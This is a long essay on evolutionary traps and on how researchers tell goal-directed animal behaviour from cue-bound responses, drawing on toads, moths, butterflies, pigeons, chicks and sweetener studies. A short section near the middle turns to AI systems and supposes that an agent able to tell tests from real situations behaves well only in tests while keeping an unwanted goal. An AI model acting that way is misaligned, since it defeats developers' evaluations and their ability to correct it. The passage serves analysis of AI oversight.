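Four bottles on open ground can show that bottles attract males, but not that males prefer them to females. The beetles probably lose matings, but nobody has measured this loss the way Weldon and Haddad measured the buntings' breeding success. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (Greggor et al., 2019) cites the beetles as an example of animals that waste time and energy on something harmless in itself.

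The males' persistence could be a cue-bound response, or they could have a goal of mating and mistake the bottle for a female, so it isn't evidence for either the extended or the exposed reading over the other. The trap has probably become less effective without any change in the beetles, because later stubbies were mostly darker and lacked the bumps.

### Adapting before the numbers run out

If an ecological trap persists, the population has to adapt. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* (Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues, 2022) models wasps that lay their eggs inside other insects and encounter an invasive host in which their young die. The wasps could escape the trap by evolving either to avoid the new host or to produce young that survive in it. Either change takes generations, during which the population may be shrinking. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue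 when inherited change restores population growth in time to prevent extinction.

Suppose that a trap causes a population of 10,000 animals to decline by 30% a generation. After t generations the number left is:

10,000 × 0.7ᵗ

The population would be 138 after 12 generations and 97 after 13. If a population of fewer than 100 is likely to die out, because of inbreeding, a bad winter or trouble finding mates, adaptation has to take effect before the thirteenth generation. In a worse trap that halved the population each generation, it would fall below 100 after seven generations.

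Suppose a few animals already carry a variant that keeps them out of the trap, and they pass it on to all their young. Suppose also that their numbers grow by 20% each generation while those of the other animals fall by 30%.

| Generation | No carriers at the start | 1 carrier | 100 carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,681 | 1,683 | 1,913 |
| 10 | 282 | 289 | 899 |
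| 13 | 97 | 108 | 1,166 |
| 15 | 47 | 63 | 1,588 |
| 20 | 8 | 46 | 3,842 |

With 100 carriers, the population falls to about 900 and then recovers. With one carrier, it stays below 100 from generation 14 to generation 25, and the calculation understates the risk because the only carrier can easily die before it breeds. During the first five generations, an observer counting animals could hardly tell the three populations apart.

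A population may lack the variation required for selection to act. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) bred spider mites for ten generations under three regimes of selection on host plant choice. The mites kept choosing cucumber over tomato, and by the end this choice was harming them.

*How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher et al., 2012) presents a model which suggests that traps created by damaging existing habitat are more likely to cause extinction than traps added as new habitat. One likely reason is that an animal that avoids an added trap still has all the old habitat to live in.

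### Black snakes and cane toads

In 1935 people brought the cane toad to Australia, which had no native toads. The toad's poison stops the hearts of many predators that try to eat it. The red-bellied black snake mostly eats frogs, so its numbers reportedly collapsed where toads arrived.

Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, caught twelve black snakes from places that toads had occupied for 40 to 60 years and twelve from places without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its main poison glands removed. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the snakes from toad-free places also ate the toad, but none of the snakes from places with toads did. Snakes that lived with toads were also more resistant to the poison. The same dose slowed their swimming less, and resistance was higher where toads had been present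 for longer.

The snakes all ate frogs, so their general appetite had evidently not fallen. The change was in which prey they would accept. It took fewer than 23 snake generations, and selection had variation to act on from the start, since half of the snakes that had never met a toad refused one.

Phillips and Shine also tested whether a snake could learn to refuse poisonous prey. They fed dead mice and lizards to snakes that had never encountered toads, then gave each snake one mouse or lizard laced with toad poison. The dose was about two-thirds of what would kill half of the snakes, and it more than halved a snake's speed for over a day. Afterwards, the snakes ate that kind of prey as readily as before. Repeated smaller doses didn't increase their resistance either.

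These results make inherited change the most likely explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Phillips and Shine caught the snakes in the wild instead of raising them from birth, and snakes that fail to learn from a poisoned mouse might still learn from a toad. They also note that selection may have favoured either snakes that avoid toads from birth or snakes that can learn from a single bad experience.

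Some predators have not recovered. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, surveyed two species of large monitor lizard (goannas) at 45 sites. Populations of one species, *Varanus panoptes*, collapsed when toads arrived and at most sites showed no sign of recovery, even where toads had been present for up to 80 years. Toads had little effect on the numbers of the other species, perhaps because it had more alternative food.

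### Moths under city lights

Moths that fly to lamps lose time for feeding and mating and are easier for predators to catch. In 2016 Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert reported that spindle ermine moths from brightly lit towns flew to light 30% less than moths from dark countryside. They had collected caterpillars in France and Switzerland and raised them in the same conditions. They released the adults (1,048 moths, according to IFLScience) at one end of a large cage and, eight hours later, counted how many were in a light trap at the other end.

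City moths may avoid lamps because they fly less in general, although the obvious interpretation is that they evolved a weaker response to light. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, measured the same moths, which had been frozen. The city moths had slightly smaller wings, with a wing area 3.9% smaller in city males than in country males. Females with small wings were also less likely to have ended up in the trap, and this tendency was weaker in males.

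If that is right, lamps may not have been the cause. The moths' caterpillars live on spindle trees, which are probably scattered in a city, so a moth that wanders off may not find another. Selection against wandering would reduce visits to lamps as a side effect. But a difference of a few per cent in wing size is unlikely to explain all of a 30% difference in behaviour, and Van de Schoot and colleagues could not measure the moths' eyes. They also note that the moths' mothers, or the moths' own first days as caterpillars in the wild, may have influenced the result.

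### The butterflies that adapted too well

Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly of western North America, lays its eggs on a few kinds of plant. At Schneider's Meadow in Nevada it traditionally used *Collinsia*, a small wildflower that soon withers. A female that spent longer feeding as a caterpillar could lay more eggs, but she laid them later, and more of her young starved when the plants died.

Cattle ranchers had brought in a European weed, the narrow-leaved plantain, which freed the butterflies from this trade-off. Caterpillars survived better on it from the start, although they grew more slowly. Singer (2011), in *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom*, reports that the proportion of butterflies preferring plantain rose from 5% in 1982 to 52% in 1990, or eight generations at one per year. The change could happen this quickly because about 90% of the variation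 in preference was heritable.

By the mid-2000s every butterfly in the meadow depended on plantain. In 2005 the ranch removed its cattle. Grass grew around the plantains and cooled them by about 7°C, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*. The caterpillars could not cope with the cold, and the population had died out by 2008. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response*, argue that it would have survived if some butterflies had still used *Collinsia*, which grew in drier places that the grass did not affect.

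Singer and Parmesan had predicted this extinction in 1993, reasoning that people can change how they use land faster than butterflies can evolve. They did not predict that checkerspots from elsewhere would recolonise the meadow, which happened in 2013–14. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer recalls that they were horrified to find butterflies when they returned to confirm the extinction. The new butterflies laid eggs only on *Collinsia*.

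Selection had changed which plant prompted a female to lay. For decades, the butterflies that preferred plantain left more offspring in each year's conditions. Depending on a single plant did not reduce their fitness in any year before 2005, so selection did not preserve the old preference as a fallback. Their adaptation created a trap that had not existed while they were adapting.

### Teaching quolls and goannas

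Predators can also learn to avoid toads if the first one does not kill them. Greggor and colleagues distinguish traps that allow an animal only one response in its life from traps that allow several. Eating a large toad is usually fatal, so the predator rarely gets to use what it learned. Other animals survive the mistake but never see its result. For example, a frog that lays her eggs in a pond and leaves will not find out if the pond dries up.

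Australian researchers have tried to give northern quolls, small spotted marsupials that readily eat toads, a bad first experience with toads that they can survive. In a trial published in 2010, Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine fed captive quolls a dead toad too small to kill them, laced with a chemical that causes nausea. After release, the trained quolls survived longer than untrained ones. The method depends on quolls generalising from small toads to the large ones that could kill them, and Greggor and colleagues note that they do.

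Georgia Ward-Fear and her colleagues adapted the idea for wild goannas. More recently, they released young toads ahead of the main invasion so that the first toads goannas met would make them sick without killing them. Goannas persisted better in those areas than where large toads arrived first.

Each of these animals changed its response to a food after a bad outcome. This required no genetic change and can happen in a single meal. Crocodiles may have made a similar change unaided. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodiles from toad-free areas took toad and chicken baits equally often, while crocodiles living with toads mostly refused the toads. The aversion appeared in less than eight years, which is very fast for genetic change in such a long-lived animal, although the deaths of the crocodiles most inclined to eat toads could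 have contributed.

Training does not work on every species. Black snakes, for example, kept eating mice after eating a poisoned one. North American garter snakes do learn from one poisonous meal, and Phillips and Shine suggest that they evolved this ability because they often live alongside highly toxic newts.

### A new cue or a new goal?

In principle, selection could free a population from a trap by replacing a cue with a goal. A snake that represented staying alive as an outcome, and adjusted its diet to achieve it, would be safe from toads and from the next poisonous species to be introduced. None of these cases provides good evidence that this has happened.

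The snakes came to reject one kind of prey and to tolerate its poison better. The moths probably became less active. The checkerspots came to lay on a different plant. Such changes can be piecemeal, as they were in a second population of the same species at Rabbit Meadow in California. Loggers there had killed the butterflies' usual host, a lousewort, in some clearings, and their fires had made *Collinsia* in those clearings live longer. Butterflies colonised the clearings and evolved to accept *Collinsia* more readily once they had landed on it.

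The rest of the butterflies' behaviour still suited lousewort. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) reports that females in the clearings kept landing on a plant that looks like lousewort, tasting it and flying off. When they accepted the taste of *Collinsia*, many dropped to the ground to tuck their eggs under the base of the plant. This protects eggs on lousewort from grazing animals, but *Collinsia* has no such base, and some females laid under nearby logs instead. Researchers took females that had emerged in a clearing and had not yet laid, and released them in one of the two habitats. Among lousewort, 89% laid eggs and searches averaged 11 minutes, while among *Collinsia* only 20% laid eggs and searches averaged 29 minutes.

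A butterfly could have the goal of giving her caterpillars good food without knowing where to lay her eggs, so clumsiness alone doesn't rule out such a goal. But the females' steps were responses to what they saw, tasted and touched, and experience did not change which plant they chose. Selection had changed only one of the steps.

An improved ability to learn is the strongest candidate for something more like a goal. Caller and Brown (2013, *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*) compared rainbowfish from areas with and without cane toads. The fish from toad areas attacked fewer toad tadpoles from the start, but also fewer harmless native tadpoles. They were also better at learning to avoid an unfamiliar, bad-tasting food. If this difference in learning is inherited, selection has made the fish's behaviour depend more on its results.

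Even so, the fish learns from a bad taste and the quoll from nausea, both cues that used to accompany poisoning. An animal that learns from such cues can deal with more kinds of new food than one with a fixed list of prey, but it is still vulnerable to a poison that tastes good and does its damage slowly. Nobody appears to have given a poisoned mouse to black snakes from toad areas. If the snakes refused mice afterwards, that would suggest selection had improved their learning, while if they kept eating mice, it would suggest selection had changed only their response to toads.

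After a misfire, a population's behaviour may serve reproduction again because selection has adjusted a cue, a threshold or a level of activity. The recovery therefore adds no evidence that the animals have a hidden desire to reproduce.

### Correcting an agent after its goals show

If a new option reveals an unwanted goal in an agent, such as an AI system, the people responsible for it might hope to correct the goal and carry on. To do that, they would have to survive the first failure, recognise what caused it, still be able to change the agent, and then have another chance to see how it behaves.

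Natural selection meets the first of these requirements by spreading the risk. Many black snakes died from eating toads, but the species survived because some snakes refused them. Thousands of copies of one AI system offer less protection, since they share the same dispositions and may all respond to a new option in the same way. They are more like the population in the table that has no carriers. Developers can introduce changes much faster than mutation can, but only if they are still able to act after the first failure. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would not be able to act after the first serious failure of a superintelligent system.

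The quoll trainers solved a similar problem by keeping the animals' first mistake small. Developers can likewise offer an agent a weak or simulated version of a dangerous option and correct its behaviour. The effect on how it handles the real option depends on how the agent generalises. Quolls treat a large toad like a small one, but an agent that could distinguish tests from real situations might learn to behave well only in tests.

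Changing the behaviour may also leave the goal unchanged. A quoll trained to avoid toads still wants meat, and the training won't protect it from the next poisonous species to reach Australia. Similarly, an agent that has stopped taking one harmful option may still have the goal that made the option attractive. To find out, its developers would need to offer it another way to reach the same outcome.

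## How to tell a goal from a response tied to a cue

A male jewel beetle on a beer bottle looks the same whether he has the goal of mating or is only responding to the brown glass. His mistake supports premise 4 only if he has that goal.

Psychologists have developed tests to tell a goal from a response tied to a cue, mostly with rats, pigeons and chickens. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they add that natural selection makes unthinking behaviour look rational in an animal's usual surroundings. Experimenters therefore have to change the value of the result or what the animal must do to get it.

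### Spoiling the outcome

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes illness, repeating this until the rats ate fewer pellets. When they gave the rats the lever again, it no longer delivered anything. These rats pressed it less than rats that had not learned to link the pellets with illness, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

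Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. The lever must deliver no pellets in the final test, because a nasty taste after each press could discourage pressing directly. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. If past rewards had merely tied pressing to the sight of the lever, the illness should have made no difference.

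The test can miss a goal. In later experiments, Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill just once after they had pressed a lever for sugar water. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test, apparently because they had to find out that they now disliked it. In a similar example from Heyes and Dickinson, rats that have worked for sugar water while hungry work differently for it when thirsty only if they have already tried it while thirsty.

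A drop in the behaviour does not quite prove that the animal has a goal either. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pressing a lever and pulling a chain or the reverse, for sugar water. Immediately afterwards, half the rats got an injection that made them ill. The other half got it six hours later, when it should not have put them off the sugar. In a test the next day without sugar, the first group performed the second action less than the delayed group did, but performed the first action just as often. In a follow-up experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness performed the first action less than rats that had been given water instead. Balleine and colleagues think the action closest to the food depends on a simpler process, in which cues associated with the food become less attractive when the rat is put off the food. A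 drop in an action further from the food is better evidence that the rat is working towards an outcome.

López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite evidence that a well-practised action can become a habit that no longer responds to devaluation, though they note that another study disputes this. If the evidence is right, an animal that first pressed a lever to get food could later press it merely in response to the lever.

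A companion test examines the animal's belief that acting brings the reward, instead of its desire for the reward. Experimenters deliver the reward whether or not the animal acts, and *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals then act less often. This suggests that they track whether their actions affect the reward.

### Cancelling the reward

If a light regularly comes on just before food arrives, pigeons start to peck at the light, although pecking doesn't bring the food. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams changed the arrangement so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. A pigeon that pecked to get food should have stopped. Most of the pigeons pecked less but carried on, and lost a significant amount of food, according to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014). Other researchers have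 found similar behaviour in rats and rabbits.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that such animals still get food on some trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that the action works. Heyes and Dickinson replied by citing the record of one pigeon over 40 trials. It pecked, got no food and gradually stopped pecking. Food then began to follow the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice. If it had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it made the pigeon start pecking again.

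A simple learning rule produces the same kind of cycle. Suppose the light's pull on a pigeon is a number between 0 and 1, and the pigeon pecks whenever the number is above 0.5. The number moves 30% of the way towards 1 when food follows the light, and 30% of the way towards 0 when it doesn't. If the number starts at 1, the pigeon pecks, gets no food, and the number falls to 0.70. The pigeon pecks again and the number falls to 0.49. It then holds back and gets food, which raises the number to 0.64, so it pecks on the next trial. The pigeon never gets food twice in a row, however long this goes on, because it learns only how often food follows the light and not that pecking prevents the food.

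Real pigeons do somewhat better than this rule. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red light, at which pecking cancelled the food, with a white light, at which pecking had no effect. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference, though it did not stop them pecking. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), they separated pecks by how long they lasted. Rewards and penalties changed the number of long pecks but not short ones, and they attribute the short pecks to the pigeon's normal way of feeding. One bird may therefore make both goal-directed and cue-bound pecks at the same light.

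Sanabria and colleagues later used a slightly different procedure and found much less of this self-defeating pecking. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons in the two studies may also have differed. In their computer model, one system plans ahead and another draws the bird to whatever has come to predict food, and the balance between the two varies from bird to bird. The model reproduces both sets of results, but Lesaint and colleagues adjusted its settings by hand to fit them, so it shows only that the explanation could work.

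### Walking away from food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway in which a food cup moved whenever a chick did. For 20 hungry chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so a chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. If the cup is 30 centimetres ahead and the chick walks 10 centimetres towards it, the cup moves 20 centimetres away and the gap grows to 40. If the chick instead walks 10 centimetres the other way, the cup follows by 20 and the gap shrinks to 20.

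For 20 other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual. Only the cup moved for half of each group, while everything the chick could see moved with it for the other half. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food. Hershberger then turned off the machinery and gave each chick ten ordinary trials.

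| What moved, and how far | Trials in which chicks reached the food | Ordinary trials afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cup alone, half as far as the chick | 99% | 100% |
| All surroundings, half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup alone, twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| All surroundings, twice as far | 22% | 97% |

The chicks could evidently cope with a moving cup, but not with one that required them to walk the wrong way. Many repeatedly chased it to the end of the runway. When only the cup moved, the chicks at first learned to go to a piece of shiny tape that marked where they would meet it. But as they improved, they began turning towards the cup too early, which sent it away, and they got worse.

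Hershberger thinks a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally brings that about. On this view, the chick has a goal but no choice of means. But by Heyes and Dickinson's criterion, which requires a belief about what the action does, the chase is not goal-directed. Older birds might do better, since the chicks were only two weeks old at the end and had spent most of their lives in small, dark cages.

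One chick, No. 3, did learn to reach the food reliably in the hardest condition, failing in only 6 of his last 60 trials. He stretched his neck, looked at the tape above the cup and sidestepped until it was in front of him, then lowered his head and ate. He used an unfamiliar action to reach the same food, which is the kind of evidence for a goal that an observer would look for in the forager, though the chick may have found the method by chance. Yet whenever he lowered his head too soon and saw the cup, he chased it away as the other chicks did. The tests therefore classify pieces of behaviour, because one animal can pass and fail within a minute.

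### Insects at artificial light

In older explanations of why insects gather at lamps, the insects were often trying to get somewhere. In one, they flew to the light as they would to a gap in the leaves when escaping. In another, they steered by the moon and mistook the lamp for it. Both explanations give the insect a goal, and the second also gives it a false belief.

In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (2024), Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues filmed insects around lamps in Costa Rica. In a laboratory, they also attached tiny markers to moths and dragonflies to record their position and tilt. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it, and rarely flew straight at it. On a scale where 1 means tilting directly towards the light, common darter dragonflies scored 0.84 near a lamp and 0.17 in the dark.

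Throughout the evolution of flight, the sky has been the brightest thing in view, so an insect that keeps its back to the brightest area stays upright. Near a lamp, the same reflex tips the insect sideways and sends it in circles. An insect flying away from the lamp climbs until it stalls, and one flying over the lamp turns upside down and dives.

Fabian and colleagues tested how insects respond to light by changing where it came from. Insects flipped over and crashed when a lamp was shone onto a white sheet on the ground, but flew normally beneath a sheet lit overhead. They also switched between two lamps while insects were circling. An insect using a lamp as a compass should keep it on the same side of its body, but 25 of the 37 insects that moved to the new lamp reversed direction.

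The reflex does not explain every case. Oleander hawkmoths in the laboratory and vinegar flies flew over lamps undisturbed. Fabian and colleagues also did not test whether lamps attract insects from a distance, but they cite an experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it. This suggests that lamps mostly trap passing insects.

Close to a lamp, the extended reading fits well because a reflex that used to respond to the sky now responds to the lamp. The moth may have had a goal, such as finding a mate, but the lamp has just stopped it from flying properly, so its circling reveals nothing about what it wanted. Someone who only counted moths at a porch light might wrongly infer a hidden desire for lamps.

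### The wasp that supposedly never learns

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and see less flexibility than an animal has. A digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. In a popular story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and goes in again without it, and the same thing happens forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp genus *Sphex*, for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

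*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did repeat the trick forty times on one wasp, in a study published in 1879. But Fabre also tried it on wasps of the same species in another colony, and after a few repetitions they dragged the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham got a similar result with a wasp of another species, which stopped making the extra visit after four to seven repetitions. The book that probably brought the story to cognitive science described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but the popular version left it out.

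In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons. Even the repetition may have a purpose. Some wasps use the visit to turn round, and Brockmann thought repositioning the prey helped stop it getting stuck in the burrow.

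A wasp that repeats one step can still be flexible in others. Keijzer also describes a wasp that Walter Teschner watched on a steep slope. Her caterpillar slid away six times when she tried to pull it into her nest. On the seventh attempt, she held it above the entrance, braked it with her legs as she turned, and got it inside. This is only one observation, but it resembles the evidence for a goal in Chick No. 3, because in both cases a new action achieved the old result.

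### What a frog's signal represents

Frogs snap at flies, but also at small dark pellets thrown past them. Philosophers use this behavior to ask what the brain signal that triggers the snap represents. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the signal represents food, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it put food in their stomachs, so on her account the signal represents food and is false when a passing pellet triggers it.

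Karen Neander looks at the visual system that produces the signal. That system helped the frog's ancestors eat by detecting small, dark, moving things, so she concludes that this is what the signal represents. On her view, the signal would be false only if the frog's vision malfunctioned and triggered a snap at something else.

Jerry Fodor argued that evolution cannot settle whether frogs are snapping at flies or at small dark things. If nearly every small dark thing that moved past the ancestral frogs was a fly, selection for either response would have favoured the same frogs. Sweetness and energy are inseparable for the forager in the same way, as long as all the sweet foods contain calories. Fodor's own theory distinguishes the two responses by which one depends on the other. The frog snaps at flies only because it snaps at small dark things, and it would snap at small dark things even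 if none of them were flies. He therefore gives much the same answer as Neander, but without appealing to what the signal evolved to do.

The choice between these theories matters a good deal for premise 4. On Millikan's theory, the frog mistakes the pellet for food, and its aim is the same as before. On the other two, the frog was responding to small dark things all along. But a signal could represent food and still trigger a fixed snap, so none of the theories establishes that the frog has a goal and adjusts its behaviour to reach it. Allen (1995) suggests that researchers can avoid such disputes by treating philosophical theories as starting points for experiments.

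### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter could apply this definition without knowing what the system represents. A rock of the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

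Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips into the other. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. By heading right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and by heading left, 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way with probability 0.75, heading right gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.30, and heading left gives 0.70. If the mouse is an agent and has had enough trials to notice the change, it will start heading left. Hershberger made much the same change for his chicks, and most of them kept heading toward the food.

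An animal's failure to escape an evolutionary trap is evidence against its being an agent only if the animal had a chance to notice the problem and adapt. A predator that dies from eating its first toxic toad had no such chance.

Whether something counts as an agent under this definition also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, its thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But a designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as one. Kenton and colleagues say the same of many AI systems trained by reward. These systems no longer adapt after training, but training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour.

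Black snakes fit this pattern, since their lineage came to refuse toads even though individual snakes did not learn from a poisoned meal. When organisms seem to aim at reproduction, as in premise 2, their lineage may likewise have adjusted over many generations. In that case, no individual needs to have aimed at reproduction or hidden a different goal.

A system that passes this test may still have a different goal from the one an experimenter names. Kenton and colleagues point out that a model that leaves out what an agent ultimately wants will show some cause of that thing as the goal. An experimenter who measures only cheese will conclude that the mouse wants cheese, even if it ultimately wants the taste or the energy.

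### Sorting the animal cases

| Case | Best-supported reading | Main evidence or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Insects circling lamps | Extended | They tilt towards the light instead of flying to it |
| Warblers feeding cuckoo chicks | Extended, probably | Playing a cuckoo's calls makes them bring more food |
| Pigeons pecking a light that cancels food | Partly formed, partly extended | The light's pull is learned, but the short pecks come from normal feeding |
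| Gull chicks pecking a striped rod | Unclear, probably extended | They may want food and mistake the rod for it |
| Black snakes eating toads | Unclear | They kept eating mice after a poisoned one, but may not have linked the illness to the mouse |
| Beetles mounting bottles | Unclear | They may want to mate, or only respond to colour and texture |
| Frogs snapping at pellets | Unclear | The answer depends partly on the theory of representation |

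None of these animals is a clear example of the exposed reading, which premise 4 needs. That is partly because the researchers who described the misfires were seldom testing for goals. A researcher could test the beetles, for example, by putting a bottle behind a clear barrier, so that a male had to walk away from the bottle to get around the barrier. A male that took the detour would probably be pursuing something, but it could be either the bottle or a female he mistook it for.

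Rats have passed the devaluation test, so it would be surprising if people had no such goals. It is therefore more plausible that a new option has exposed a hidden goal when a person chooses a sweetener or a contraceptive than when a moth flies to a lamp.

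## Sweeteners, processed food and drugs

People who put sucralose in their coffee seem to have wanted the sweetness all along, not the calories that used to come with it. Experiments on mice allow a more exact test because researchers can vary the taste and the sugar independently. A mouse's choice between sweetener and water suggests a different goal from its choice between sweetener and sugar.

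### Sugar without sweetness

*Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on mice that cannot taste sweetness. At first these mice drank no more sugar water than plain water. The researchers then alternated the two for six days, as Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* describes. Afterwards the mice drank significantly more sugar water than plain water, although they still couldn't taste the sweetness. They did not learn to prefer sucralose, so the preference for sugar must have come from something that happened after they swallowed it. The mice were short of food and water, which may have strengthened the effect.

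The same learning changes what ordinary mice choose, even when they have plenty to eat. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) offered them glucose and the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that mice initially find about equally attractive. Within 48 hours the mice were drinking almost only glucose.

Tan and colleagues traced the signal from the intestine along the vagus nerve to a group of neurons in the brainstem. Glucose in the gut activated these neurons, and cutting the nerve stopped the response. When they silenced the neurons, mice still chose both sweet liquids over water, but they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener. Mice are therefore immediately attracted to sweet taste and have a separate way of learning which sweet things contain sugar.

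In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) found that the signal starts in certain cells in the gut lining. They threaded a flexible optical fibre into the intestines of mice and used light to switch these cells off. Sucrose (table sugar) then made up 59% of what the mice drank, and sucralose made up the rest. In mice whose cells did not respond to the light, sucrose made up 91%. The preference for sucrose returned when the light was off.

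Sucralose in the gut also excites the vagus nerve, but through a different chemical messenger. Of 54 nerve cells that Buchanan and colleagues observed, 41% responded only to sucrose and 22% only to sucralose. But only the signal from sugar makes mice prefer the drink that triggered it.

### A second cue

The gut sensor evidently responds to glucose and its close relatives rather than to energy itself, so its signal is another cue that usually accompanies energy. Tan and colleagues gave mice a molecule that resembles glucose but supplies no calories, and the mice came to prefer it to the sweetener, just as they prefer glucose. Fructose created no preference, even though it supplies calories. Sucralose activates only the tongue, but Tan and colleagues suggest that chemists could develop a sweetener that also activates the gut sensor.

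The animal might still tell the calorie-free molecule from glucose. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2018) compared the two directly in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*. When a mouse licked one flavour of water, a pump put glucose into its stomach, and when it licked the other, the pump delivered the calorie-free molecule. After four sessions with each flavour, the glucose flavour's share of licks in a test with the pump off had risen from 43% to 92%. The researchers then swapped the flavours, and over six more sessions the share of licks for the flavour now paired with glucose rose from 8% to 78%.

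Glucose also raised dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, when the researchers put it into the vein that carries nutrients from the gut to the liver, but the substitute did not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using glucose for energy matters, as well as detecting it. Each feeding group had only six mice, and a weaker solution had a smaller effect.

A mouse is therefore most like the forager who wants both sweetness and energy, except that it needs a day or two to learn which drink supplies the energy. It was attracted to sweetness before it encountered the sweetener, and it learned to prefer sugar over the sweetener through experience, using mechanisms it already had. An observer who offered only sweetener and water would have seen the mouse's attraction to sweetness but not its preference for sugar.

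This complicates the sucralose example but doesn't overturn it. Neither the tongue nor the gut sensor represents descendants, so nothing here suggests that mice want to reproduce when they eat. But mice can detect that a sweetener lacks calories and change what they drink, so their appetite doesn't simply continue as before when chemists remove the calories. The same may be true of people. Tan and colleagues observe that sweeteners have been in consumer products for over four decades with negligible effect on sugar consumption, although habit and price could also explain that.

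There is little direct evidence about people. Buchanan and colleagues grew gut tissue from one human donor and found that sucrose, but not sucralose, made it release the messenger that signals sugar in mice. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the rodent experiments do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose. Unlike mice, people may also pick sucralose because they know that sugar is fattening.

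### Eating more without enjoying it more

Processed food is a broader test of what happens when a food's cues no longer match its nourishment. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a hospital unit for four weeks, eating unprocessed food for two weeks and ultra-processed food for the other two. Manufacturers make ultra-processed food mostly from cheap refined ingredients and additives. The researchers served about twice what each person needed, matched the menus for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told people to eat as much as they liked. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, whereas they lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet.

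Yet they rated the two sets of meals as about equally pleasant. Some writers describe such food as a supernormal stimulus, like the gull chicks' red rod. The food drew a stronger response as measured by how much people ate, but not by how much they said they enjoyed it.

Hall and colleagues consider several other explanations. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute. For illustration, if a person began to feel full only after ten minutes of eating, the extra speed alone would add 170 calories to a meal and 510 to a day. The solid food in the ultra-processed meals also had about 85% more calories per gram.

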